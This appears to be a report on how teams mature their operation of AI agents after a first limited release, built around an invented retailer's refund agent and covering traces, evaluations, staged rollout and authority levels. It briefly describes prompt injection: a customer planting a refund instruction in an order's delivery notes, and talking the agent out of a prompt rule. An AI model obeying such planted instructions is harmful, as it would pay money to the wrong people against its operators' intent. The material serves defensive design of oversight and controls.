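# Maturity stages for teams running AI agents after a first safe release

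## What a first safe release leaves to be done

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It might read a record, send a message or change some data, then use the result to choose its next step. A cautious company starts with a few users, a narrow task and a person who checks the agent's proposed actions. If that first release causes no serious harm, the team running the agent has to decide whether to add users, let the agent do more by itself, improve how the team works first, or leave things as they are. Software engineers have argued over a similar decision since the 1980s under the heading of "maturity". People who advise teams with agents have borrowed the word, often without specifying what should mature.

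### The refund agent

An invented retailer has customers who write in about late parcels, wrong sizes and broken goods. Its support agent can read order records, draft replies and propose refunds. In the first release, the agent receives messages only from customers in one country, and only about clothing. Staff edit and send each reply. No money moves until a member of staff has looked at the proposed refund and consented to it. Consent given before an action takes effect is called an approval. The agent proposes 2,000 refunds in the first period.

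A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to stop. In a typical run, the agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, finds that the carrier lost the parcel, drafts an apology and proposes a 30-dollar refund. The trace is the stored record of the run. It contains the customer's message, what the model wrote, each call to the order database and what the database returned. A week later, the team can use the trace to find out whether the agent proposed the refund because the parcel was lost or because it had opened somebody else's order. Terms vary by company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls an attempt at a test task a "trial" and its record a "transcript" or "trace".

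Before a new version of the agent reaches customers, the team tests it on an evaluation set, a collection of tasks with stated success conditions. One task might be a complaint from last year with the names changed. The agent would succeed if it proposed a 30-dollar refund to the account that paid, and nothing else. One success is weak evidence because model outputs vary between runs, so Anthropic runs several trials.

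The agent's authority is what it may do, on which data, up to what limit, and whether it needs approval. The refund agent may read clothing orders and propose refunds up to the price of the goods, but it may not pay out any money by itself. A team can group actions with similar consequences, such as all refunds below 50 dollars, into an action class and grant or refuse authority for the whole class.

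A serious error is an action that is hard to undo or whose harm the team has said in advance it will not accept. The retailer has listed two: a refund to the wrong person, and a reply that reveals one customer's order to another. A clumsy apology or a refund of $32 instead of $30 does not count. The retailer does count a proposal or draft that would have led to either serious error, even if staff stopped it, because otherwise careful staff would make a bad agent look good. Writing the list in advance matters because a team that decides afterwards which errors were serious can always keep its record clean.

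### What "safe" means after 2,000 proposals

At the end of the period, the retailer's team has counted no serious errors and calls the release safe. But the team knows only that nobody saw a serious error under the conditions of that period.

Whether anyone notices a mistake depends on how carefully they check. An approver who opens the order record will notice that the refund is going to the wrong account, but one with thirty proposals waiting may miss it. A customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it. A count of zero incidents therefore reflects both the agent and the people who watched it, and the team cannot tell from it how either would do alone.

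The conditions were also easy. Customers in other countries write in other languages and have different legal rights to a refund, and furniture is not returned by post. Some cases, such as an order that two people paid for and one disputes, are so rare that 2,000 proposals may contain none.

Hostile input is another remaining problem. Suppose a customer writes in an order's delivery notes that the parcel is lost and that the agent should refund it in full. The agent reads those notes when it looks up the order, and may take them for an instruction. A period in which no customer tried this gives the team almost no evidence of what would happen if one did. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed scheme for grading single releases of agents, lists injected instructions among the failures that arrived with agents, along with runs that never end, external actions that nobody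 can reverse, and changes that a provider makes to its model without telling anyone.

Everything the retailer has counted comes from one model with one set of instructions and tools. If the provider replaces that model without notice, the 2,000 proposals become the record of a system that no longer exists, and the team may not know it.

The largest gap is the lack of evidence about how the agent performs without supervision. If the retailer now wants the agent to pay small refunds by itself, it has no record of the agent doing so, because every run so far was supervised.

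### Three things that can mature

Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at the Indian company Algen.AI, grouped the maturity and governance schemes they could verify according to what each one assesses. Some assess whether an organisation is ready to adopt or govern agents, others rank agents by capability or autonomy, and a few assess the individual agent. A team can be far along on one of these and have made no progress on another.

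Practices such as keeping traces, maintaining an evaluation set, training approvers and knowing who may switch an agent off belong to the organisation and outlast any single agent. Authority is specific to one agent and can change in an afternoon, since a new setting is enough to let the refund agent pay out up to 50 dollars.

The evidence behind a release is what tests and records show about one particular version, and it ages quickly. In the scheme that Naik and colleagues propose, a grade applies only to the version assessed and lapses with the next release. They also keep the quality of a safeguard apart from the proof that it exists. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets the top rating for quality and a place near the bottom of the scale for evidence. The retailer's rule that no refund goes out without approval could be a sentence in a manual, a condition in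 the code, or something the team has tested by having the agent try to pay. The rule is the same in all three cases, but the team has very different grounds for relying on it. (Nobody has yet validated the grades themselves, as Naik and colleagues acknowledge.)

At the end of its first period, the retailer has decent practices, an agent with very little authority, and evidence that covers a narrow set of conditions. If it switches to a cheaper model, its practices and the agent's authority stay the same, but most of the evidence no longer applies until the team reruns the evaluation set. A competitor might let its agent pay refunds of up to 200 dollars unsupervised and store no traces. That competitor would rank well ahead on a scale of autonomy, but it could not say how many of its refunds went to the wrong person. A bank with twenty years of disciplined software work and an agent it switched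 on last week has strong practices but little evidence about the agent, and people may be tempted to accept the bank's good name in place of that evidence.

### Four stages

The path from a limited release to using agents throughout a company can be divided in many ways. The four stages below are this report's own arrangement of what published guides share, and do not come from any single standard.

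| Stage | Users | Authority | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Few users, narrow tasks | The agent reads, drafts and proposes | A person approves every consequential action |
| Wider use | More users and more kinds of case | Unchanged | A person still approves every consequential action, at higher volume |
| Delegated action | As in wider use | Some action classes take effect without prior approval | Automatic checks for the delegated classes, approval for the rest |
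| Many agents | Several teams, on shared systems | Each agent has its own | The teams must also watch how the agents affect one another |

An automatic check is a rule or a model that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, such as a rule that blocks a second refund on the same order. At the stage of delegated action, the retailer might let refunds below 50 dollars go through with only these checks. With many agents, the retailer's warehouse team may run an agent that edits the same order records that the refund agent reads, so the refund agent may act on the warehouse agent's mistakes.

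Wider use and delegated action are separate stages because a team that adds customers and removes approval in the same week won't know which change to undo if errors rise. The team also needs an expansion criterion, a condition that must hold before the agent gets more users or authority, and it needs to write this criterion before the data arrive. No team has to reach the last stage in the table, and some will do best to stay in the first.

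### Maturity models

A maturity model describes development in ordered levels, with the practices expected at each. The model that most later ones imitate began when the US federal government wanted a method for assessing the firms that wrote its software. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on one in November 1986. Watts Humphrey had just arrived there from IBM, where colleagues under his direction had adapted for software a five-stage grid by the quality management writer Philip Crosby. Humphrey (1987) published an early version of the framework in *Characterizing the Software Process*. The institute issued a questionnaire to go with it, which many users mistook for the model itself, and six years later the institute was still complaining about this.

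*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes five maturity levels. At the Initial level, success depends on individual effort. At the Repeatable level, an organisation tracks cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project. At the Defined level, it has a written standard process, which each project adapts. At the Managed level, it measures the process and the quality of the product, and at the Optimizing level, it uses those measurements to change the process itself. Every level above Initial has its own "key process areas", which are clusters of related practices with goals attached. Project planning belongs to the Repeatable level, peer review to Defined and defect prevention to Optimizing. To reach a level, an organisation must meet all the goals of that level's key process areas.

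For agents, the most important part of the maturity model is the order of its levels. Paulk and colleagues call skipping levels counterproductive because practices without a foundation fail under stress, when people need them most. For example, an organisation that collects measurements before its projects share a process gets numbers that are hard to compare across projects. Two agent teams that define a serious error differently would have the same trouble comparing their counts. The rule isn't absolute, since even a level 1 organisation may benefit from peer review. The maturity model also describes levels 4 and 5 largely by analogy with other industries, because so few organisations had reached them. Paulk and colleagues expected the step from level 1 to level 2 to take up to several years and each later step about two, whereas the AI model inside an agent can change overnight.

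By the late 1990s, software, systems engineering and integrated product development had separate maturity models, and organisations that used several had to reconcile them. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which first appeared in 2000, merged the three. The Software Engineering Institute's *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* (2010) offers two routes through the same 22 process areas. On the staged route, each level has a fixed set of areas, and the whole organisation gets one rating from 1 to 5. On the continuous route, the organisation picks the areas that matter to its business and raises each separately, from 0 (incomplete) to 3 (defined). It might aim for 3 in risk management but only 1 in managing suppliers.

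The continuous route fits each firm better but makes firms harder to compare. Two firms at maturity level 3 have met the same goals, while two profiles are comparable only if both firms chose the same areas. The Software Engineering Institute therefore defined an equivalence between the routes. A firm on the continuous route has the equivalent of maturity level 3 once it reaches capability level 3 in all 18 of the areas assigned to maturity levels 2 and 3. CMMI has since dropped the formal split, though an appraisal can still yield either kind of level. The choice remains open for agents. Under a staged model, the retailer could not move to delegated action until every practice on a list was in place. If each practice advanced separately, it could work on traces and evaluation for a year and leave the rest.

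### Three views of how to advance

People disagree about what should change after a first safe release. Some would widen each agent's authority one class of action at a time, based on that agent's record. Others would move the whole organisation up through maturity levels, and give an agent more authority only when the practices around it can support that. Others would keep agents on bounded tasks and see no need for a later stage. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), an interview study of 12 companies, describes practice of this last kind. Where companies had put task agents into production, the tasks were bounded, and people, tests or other guardrails checked the output before it went any further. Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. How much do 2,000 proposals without a serious error prove? Do the people who approve refunds catch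 the ones they should refuse? Do organisations with mature practices get better results, or only better documentation? And what should make a team take back authority it has given?

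## Learning from a limited release and opening it to more users

Whichever of the three views the retailer's managers hold, their work over the next few months is much the same. They need to find out what went wrong in the first period, fix it, and check that the fix still works as more customers use the agent. The agent's authority stays the same throughout.

### Storing traces and choosing which to read

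The first job is to store every trace in full. A log that records only "refund proposed, 30 dollars" isn't enough to find the cause of an error, because two runs may reach the same figure in different ways. Besides the run itself, each trace should include which version of the model and instructions was running and what the approver did with the proposal. Traces contain customers' names and orders, so the retailer also has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

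Full records also help when people disagree about whether an agent has got worse. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had declined. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo had published an independent audit of 6,852 stored sessions. The audit covered 234,760 tool calls, which she could not have examined if only the final answers had been saved.

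The retailer has 2,000 traces and can't read them all closely, so it has to choose a sample. Husain and Shankar (2025) point out in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that a sample drawn from complaints, the obvious place to start, misses whatever users don't report. Unusually long or slow runs may be fine, and a model that flags likely failures tends to flag kinds that are already known. Husain and Shankar therefore include some randomly chosen traces in every batch.

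Suppose the retailer's team reads 100 traces, 30 from complaints and 70 picked at random. Two of the random ones contain the same mistake. In one, a customer had bought three 30-dollar shirts on a three-for-two offer, paid 60 dollars and returned one shirt. She had effectively paid 20 dollars per shirt, but the agent proposed a 30-dollar refund. The approver saw that the refund matched the shirt's list price and approved it. The customer received ten dollars too much and did not complain.

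hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, reviewing at least 100 new traces in each cycle of two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between, and starting a new round after any change of model or prompt. If a random sample turns up few problems, *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends writing requests that deliberately test the agent's rules. For example, the retailer could plant a false instruction in an order's delivery notes and see how the agent responds.

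### Sorting failures by cause

Bad traces are hard to act on until somebody has sorted them. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a method for this that comes from qualitative social research. Someone who knows the work, such as an experienced member of the support staff, reads traces and writes open-ended notes on whatever looks wrong, then groups the notes into kinds of failure and counts each kind. They keep reading until new traces reveal no new kinds of failure, which usually takes at least 100 traces.

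A language model can help with the search, but only after a person has annotated about 30 traces alone. Husain and Shankar (2026) explain in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that a model's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that depend on knowing the product. They also suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, the amount, the address and the apology will all be wrong too, and a team that counts these as four separate failures will look for four fixes instead of one.

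Failures should be grouped by cause, because failures with the same symptom can need different fixes. The retailer's reader finds several wrong amounts. In some cases, the agent ignored the discount, which the order database lists on a separate line. In others, it applied an expired returns policy. Fixing the first problem means changing how the agent gets its figures, while fixing the second means updating the policy document.

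Once the team knows the pattern, it searches all 2,000 traces and finds 58 cases in which a customer returned part of a discounted order. In 41 of them, the agent had proposed refunding the full listed price. Approvers had corrected three without telling anyone, and the other 38 cost the retailer ten dollars each, or 380 dollars in total. None of them counts as a serious error, and the team might reasonably have accepted the loss if it were not about to open the agent to ten times as many customers.

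### Turning a failure into an evaluation task

The team writes the shirt refund as a task. The input is the customer's message, with her name changed, and a copy of the order. The agent succeeds if it proposes only a 20-dollar refund to the account that paid. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a good test for whether a task is clear enough: two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on an attempt. If two of the retailer's support staff disagree about whether the customer should get 20 dollars or 30, the problem is in the refund policy, and changing the agent won't fix it.

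Next, the team needs a check that determines whether an attempt passed. Wherever possible, it should examine what the agent changed, because an agent can tell a customer that her refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. In an illustrative refund task from Anthropic, ordinary code confirms that the ticket is resolved, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund was at most 100 dollars, while a second model judges whether the reply showed empathy. These checks would have let the shirt refund through, since 30 dollars is below the limit. A limit catches very large mistakes, but a task that tests refund amounts also has to specify the correct amount.

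Code can easily check a sum of money, but tone needs a judge, and if that judge is a model, it needs testing too. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes how the company tested model judges for Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. At least three product experts labelled real conversations, and the team compared the model's verdicts with theirs using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The first judges scored 0.02, barely better than chance. After repeated changes to their prompts, they reached 0.61, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.69. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure that a model is to judge. A small team will make faster progress by starting with the failures that code can check.

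A single task can also push the agent too far the other way. Anthropic found that if it tested only whether a model searched the web when it should, the model might end up searching for almost everything. The retailer therefore adds two variants of the shirt task. In one, the customer returns all three shirts and should get 60 dollars. In the other, there was no discount, and the customer should get 30 dollars.

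The team runs each task ten times, and the current version of the agent passes the shirt task three times. Ordinary software can divide up a discount reliably, so an engineer changes the order tool to return what the customer actually paid for each item, rather than adding an instruction about discounts. The new version passes the shirt task all ten times but fails a task about a lost parcel that the old version passed. The new figure leaves out postage, so the refund is four dollars short. She corrects the tool and reruns the whole set, and every task passes. Without the lost-parcel task, the retailer would have fixed an overpayment nobody had reported and started underpaying other customers, who would have complained.

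### How an evaluation set ages

Anthropic divides evaluation tasks into capability tasks and regression tasks. Capability tasks measure what the agent can't yet do, so a team should expect it to fail most of them at first. Regression tasks check that the agent can still do what it already does, and it should pass nearly all of them every time. When the agent starts to pass a capability task reliably, the task "graduates" into the regression set. The shirt task graduated in a week. A team that combines both kinds in a single score can't tell whether the agent has gained a new ability or lost an old one.

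Near-perfect reliability requires stricter scoring than the term suggests. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 75% success rate on a task gets it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If the retailer's agent handled discounted returns correctly in 90% of runs, ten such customers would all get the right amount only about 35% of the time. The first measure may be the useful one for a programmer who can try again, but the second suits the retailer better because each customer gets only one refund.

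Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. This reasoning doesn't apply to rare and serious errors, and a team may have to write tasks for those before it has seen one. Husain and Shankar expect a set to grow to 100 tasks or more as it comes to cover each important workflow and known failure.

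Old test sets also give misleading results for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Once the agent passes every task, the set can still show a decline but not an improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review software company that was at first unimpressed by a new Claude model because Qodo's tests were too short to show gains on longer work. Sometimes the test is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, where one check rejected "96.12" because the required answer was "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Anthropic's rule is not to trust a score until someone has read some of the traces behind it.

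A single overall score is a poor guide to what to do next. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see a combined score move by a few points and don't know why. Mullen and Gunderman, both Google engineers, prefer tests of particular behaviours. If the retailer reports separate scores for "discounts", "postage" and "wrong account", a drop in one shows the team where to look.

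### The owner, the off switch and the incident log

The agent needs one named owner who decides on changes to it and stays in that role after the launch team has moved on. Whenever the agent is running, someone must also be on call who can reach the off switch and use it without asking permission. If that person needs a manager's consent, the agent will keep running until the manager answers.

The team should rehearse the stop, since an untested off switch may not stop everything the team expects it to. The rehearsal should check whether the switch halts runs already under way or only prevents new ones, and what happens to refunds that staff have approved but the bank has not yet received. The team should also try to undo some actions. The retailer makes ten test refunds and tries to reverse them. It will probably learn that it can cancel a payment within the first hour or so but can only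 ask for the money back after that, and that it cannot recall an email at all. Any action that is hard to undo belongs on the list of serious errors.

The incident log records everything that went wrong or nearly did. Each entry needs a severity grade that, like the retailer's count of serious errors, doesn't depend on whether staff stopped the action in time. A draft that reveals another customer's order gets the top grade even if the approver deletes it. The overpayment for the shirt went through, but its grade is low because the error was minor. A separate column records whether the action took effect.

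It also helps to record who noticed each problem. Someone reading traces found the shirt refunds, after 38 approvals. If most entries start with a customer's complaint, the retailer's own checks are finding few of the problems, which is useful to know before it adds more customers.

### How many teams keep traces and run evaluations

Many teams monitor and evaluate their agents to some extent, but fewer do so thoroughly. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports 1,340 responses to a survey the company ran in November and December 2025. Some 89% of respondents had some form of observability for their agents, but only 62% had traces that let them inspect individual steps and tool calls. About 52% ran evaluations on test sets, and 37% evaluated live runs. Among respondents who already had agents in production, 71.5% had full tracing, but nearly 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools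 for tracing and evaluation, and 63% of respondents work in technology, so the shares across all industries are probably lower.

An academic study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found fewer evaluation sets than LangChain did. Of the 20 teams interviewed, all with agents in production or in pilots, 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. In the accompanying survey, 74% of respondents used people to check outputs, though only 31 answered that question. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which also have an interest in the field. The two studies may differ because of wording, since a team with a dozen examples in a spreadsheet could tell LangChain that it tests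 on a set.

This is partly because checking an agent's work can be hard. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, and the team learns whether the agent was right only later, from delays and financial losses. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, describes the same difficulty. The practitioners want automated tests but for now rely heavily on intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. The retailer's task is easier because its database usually contains the right answer.

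These figures all date from 2025 and may understate current practice. Another vendor, Cleanlab, found in *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) that customer support was among the most common uses and that support teams began with constrained, measurable work because errors reach users directly.

### Releasing a new version in steps

The retailer first sends one customer in twenty, picked at random, to the corrected refund agent and leaves the rest with the old version. Both versions have to run in the same weeks, since returns after a holiday sale are very different from returns in a quiet month. Each customer stays with one version throughout, so that a complaint that takes three messages to settle doesn't pass between two agents. If the new version does at least as well, the retailer raises its share of customers to a fifth, then half, then all, while keeping the old version ready to take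 the traffic back.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows why a team shouldn't rely on its tests alone. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces the decline in quality that users had noticed to three changes. In early March, the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to cut delays, after tests had indicated only a slight loss of quality. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. In late March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. In April, Anthropic added an instruction for the agent to write less. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem with the instruction, but a broader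 evaluation later found a 3% drop in performance.

The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were running a different build from the public one. Because each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, the complaints together looked like a general decline. A team that makes one change at a time and marks every trace with its version has a much better chance of telling such faults apart.

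Since then, Anthropic has promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which hold a version at one step for a minimum time even if its results look good. These measures might not have caught all three faults. Users noticed the lower effort soon after release, so a small group might have been enough to reveal it. The idle-session bug needed sessions that people had left and come back to, which is a reason for soak periods. The third fault caused a 3% drop, which is hard to see in a small share of traffic. Gradual release is better at limiting how many people a fault reaches than at finding subtle faults, so it can't replace the evaluation set.

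Running two versions side by side is better than waiting for complaints, because the team at least has something to compare user reports with. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier episode in which users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The company could not at first tell these reports from normal variation, and it opened an investigation only in late August.

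Changes can also come from outside. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from over a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, warns that a change of model, prompt or retrieved documents can shift costs, delays and failure rates without any obvious change in the code. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their agents. The retailer should treat a new model as a new version, even if its own software hasn't changed, and start again at one customer in twenty.

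### New customers, languages and data

Gradually releasing an agent to more of the same kind of customer differs from opening it to a new kind. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends gradual rollout and continuous monitoring in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) because nobody can foresee every risk. In May, IMDA added case studies from organisations, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Helping Clients Turn AI Investments Into AI Returns*, an article by a consultancy, recommends reviewing an agent again whenever it gets new data, new actions or a wider audience.

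Small differences can cause trouble. A customer who writes that her parcel came on 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March, depending on her country, and the date may determine whether she can still return it. Toloka, a data-labelling company that worked with Shopify on Sidekick, warns that an agent can do well in evaluation and still lose accuracy on merchants' actual phrasing and on ambiguous time periods. Toloka has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a remedy, but the retailer can test the claim without buying anything.

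The team can turn last year's complaints from the second country, and what staff did about them, into tasks before any customer there uses the agent. Shopify does something similar by having a model play the merchant and test each candidate version of Sidekick by pursuing goals taken from real conversations. For a new data source, such as the collection schedule for returned furniture, the tasks should include days when the schedule is empty, out of date or in conflict with the order record.

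After the opening, the team can learn most of what it needs to know from three running figures. The first is the cost of each settled complaint, which should include staff time. It may rise before customers notice anything, for example if the agent keeps repeating a failed lookup. The second is the number of escalations, which are cases the agent hands over to a person. A sharp rise suggests that the agent is getting work it can't do, but having no escalations at all in a new country is also suspicious, because the agent may be guessing. The third is the number of corrections, which are proposals that approvers change or refuse. Each correction is a ready-made example of a failure if the approver writes down the reason, which the three who corrected shirt refunds did not do. The correction rate can fall because the agent has improved or because approvers are paying less attention.

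The team has to split each figure by customer group. If a tenth of the customers live in the new country and staff correct 12% of the proposals there, compared with 3% at home, the overall rate rises only from 3% to 3.9%, which looks like normal weekly variation on a chart.

### Writing the expansion criteria

Before the figures come in, the retailer writes down what would justify opening the second country. The set below is a model, with invented numbers. (How large a sample must be before zero errors means much depends on statistics that the table leaves out.)

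| Measure | Threshold | Minimum sample | Who decides | What cancels the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors, including those that staff stopped | None | 2,000 proposals, and a reading of 200 random traces | The agent's owner | A single one, at any time |
| Proposals that staff change or refuse | At most 4% | The latest 1,000 proposals | Head of support | More than 6% in any week, in either country |
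| Regression tasks | Every task passes all five trials | The whole set, on the exact version due for release | Lead engineer | Any change of model, instructions or tools after the test |
| Tasks from the second country | At least 95% of trials pass, and none ends in a serious error | 60 tasks, five trials each | Head of support in that country | A kind of failure with no task to cover it |
| Cost per settled complaint | Below the cost of staff working alone | 1,000 runs | Finance manager | Two weeks in a row above it |
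| Stopping and undoing | All runs stop within five minutes, and staff reverse ten test refunds | Two rehearsals | On-call engineer | A failed rehearsal |

Each column prevents a common argument. People who want to launch will find any figures encouraging if there is no threshold, and will launch after one good week if there is no minimum sample. If the fourth column names nobody, the most impatient person will make the decision. The last column matters most after the step has been taken, because by then the retailer has told its customers and trained its staff, and going back will feel like failure.

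*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium of Swedish companies, agencies and research institutes, describes a similar approach. Teams move from proof of concept to a first product to full rollout, with thresholds set beforehand for each step. It treats these thresholds as provisional because a system's value becomes clear only in real use, and it gives the most weight to evidence from after deployment. A team could therefore excuse any missed threshold by calling it provisional. The retailer can prevent this by allowing changes to the criteria only for the next step, not the current one. If 4% turns out to be too strict, the team may argue for 5% in the third country, but it must still meet the 4% threshold before opening the second.

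Suppose the second country does open, and in the second week staff there change or refuse 7% of the agent's proposals, mostly because of misread dates. No customer has complained and no money has gone to the wrong person, but the limit in the table is 6%, so the owner closes the second country again and the team goes back to reading traces.

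## Giving an agent more authority as its record grows

The team easily fixes the misread dates by having the agent take the delivery date from the carrier's records instead of the customer's message. The team then reopens the second country, and this time the figures stay within the criteria. A few months later, the agent proposes about 500 refunds a day, 350 of them below 50 dollars. At two minutes each, staff spend nearly twelve hours a day approving these small refunds, and they refuse very few. The head of support wants the agent to pay them without staff approval.

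### Why authority might follow the action

One reason to set an agent's authority separately for each class of action is that some actions can do much more harm than others. A retailer's refund agent can look up ten thousand orders at little risk, but a single 900-dollar refund to the wrong account is expensive and may be impossible to recover. A single rating for the whole agent, or for the company that runs it, can't suit both actions. If it is strict enough for the large refund, staff will also have to approve lookups, and if it is loose enough for lookups, the large refund will go through without review.

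Evidence of an agent's reliability is specific to the task. The best guide to how a retailer's agent will handle a 30-dollar refund for a lost parcel is how it has handled thousands of similar refunds. An audit that finds the retailer's engineering department in good order is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle those refunds.

A better model doesn't by itself determine how much authority an agent should have. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a strong agent consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

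Approving requests also uses up people's attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so inattention can't explain the whole gap. Still, the figures fit the idea that a team should ask its staff fewer questions and save their time for the ones that need thought.

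Finally, a mistaken decision is easy to correct. If the agent mishandles small refunds, the retailer can require approval for them again and leave everything else as it is.

### The ladder of authority

A read-only agent can look up orders and report what it finds. It can still do harm, for instance by opening the wrong customer's record, so the team has to decide which data it may read. An agent that drafts also writes replies and proposals, which staff edit, use or discard. At the next level, the agent acts after approval. It prepares a payment, and the software sends exactly that payment once a person approves it. An agent that acts within limits pays refunds below a set amount without asking, provided they pass automatic checks, and refers the rest to staff. At the highest level, the agent acts under monitoring, and people review samples of its work and ongoing metrics afterwards. This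 suits low-stakes actions that are easy to undo, such as labelling a complaint "lost parcel", but a team might never allow it for refunds.

Each class of action has its own level of authority. In the retailer's first release, the agent drafted replies for staff to edit and send, but it could issue refunds itself after approval. Editing a draft requires reading it, but a person can approve a prepared payment without reading much, which is how 38 overpaid shirt refunds got through.

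Two schemes arrange agents in a similar order. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report on evaluating company agents, defines readiness levels from 0 to 4. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, all supported by the "pillars" of transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. The matches below between levels and stages are approximate.

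| Ladder | CAGE-1 readiness level | Three-Pillar stage |
|---|---|---|
| No access to live systems | 0, experimental: runs only in a sandbox | No equivalent |
| Read only | 1, assisted: retrieves and summarises, takes no action | Assisted: gives recommendations or analysis |
| Draft | 2, supervised: prepares actions | Assisted |
| Act after approval | 2, supervised: a person approves each action | Collaborative: people and agent plan and work together |
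| Act within limits | 3, controlled: executes limited actions within set boundaries | Supervised autonomy: carries out constrained tasks, with human review and escalation |
| Act under monitoring, with later review | 4, assured: executes approved workflows, with continuous monitoring and records that allow a replay | Governed autonomy: acts more independently within auditable policies |

The two schemes differ more in what justifies a step than in the order of the steps. Cheng and colleagues would base progress on demonstrated reliability, reducing human involvement as the agent proves consistent. Sure puts more weight on controls, which CAGE-1 scores on a separate scale. A control scores 1 if it depends on manual review, 2 if it is documented, 3 if software enforces it, and 4 if the team also monitors it and can replay its decisions. Before an agent goes into production, its high-risk controls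 should score 3 or 4. An agent that summarises public help pages needs less evidence than one that can initiate refunds.

Sure's main example is a finance agent asked to pay a vendor 75,000 dollars. Company policy requires extra approval for payments above 50,000. The requester is allowed to create payment requests, the bank details are on file, and the agent's memory shows that the company has paid this vendor before. None of that replaces the missing approval. The agent may prepare the payment, but the software holds it and records the reason. Once a finance approver consents, the same request goes through. The example is a useful caution against basing authority on the record, because an earlier payment to the vendor doesn't count as approval for a new one.

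Neither scheme is backed by results. Sure's cases are illustrative, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their framework in production. Neither scheme specifies how many successful runs would justify the next step.

Feng and colleagues order agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation.

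The roles fit the refund agent badly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, but a staff member gives approval. If staff count as the users, the agent was close to the second-highest level at its first release, because it did the work on each refund itself and asked only for consent. An agent can therefore rank high on this scale without being able to move money.

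### What replaces the approver

Besides accepting or rejecting refunds, an approver sees the name and amount, limits how quickly payments go out, and tells a colleague when something looks odd. Payments also stop when she goes home. If the retailer removes approval for refunds below 50 dollars, it needs a substitute for each of these safeguards.

A limit of 50 dollars per refund restricts the loss from each mistake, but not the total loss if the mistake is repeated. The agent might get stuck in a loop, or customers might discover a message that reliably produces a refund. The retailer expects to pay about 8,400 dollars a day in small refunds, at an average of 24 dollars each. It caps unapproved refunds at 60 an hour and 12,000 dollars a day, so they can cost at most 3,000 dollars in any hour. It also allows only one such refund per order, since the agent could otherwise pay a 120-dollar claim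 in three parts.

The agent's credentials for the payment system should let it refund less than 50 dollars to the card that paid, and do nothing else. An instruction in the prompt has the same effect in ordinary runs but fails if a customer talks the agent out of it. Instructions can also get lost. If a Claude Code user tells the agent not to publish any code, that instruction may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold. The agent also needs its own account, because if it logs in as the head of support, it can do whatever she can.

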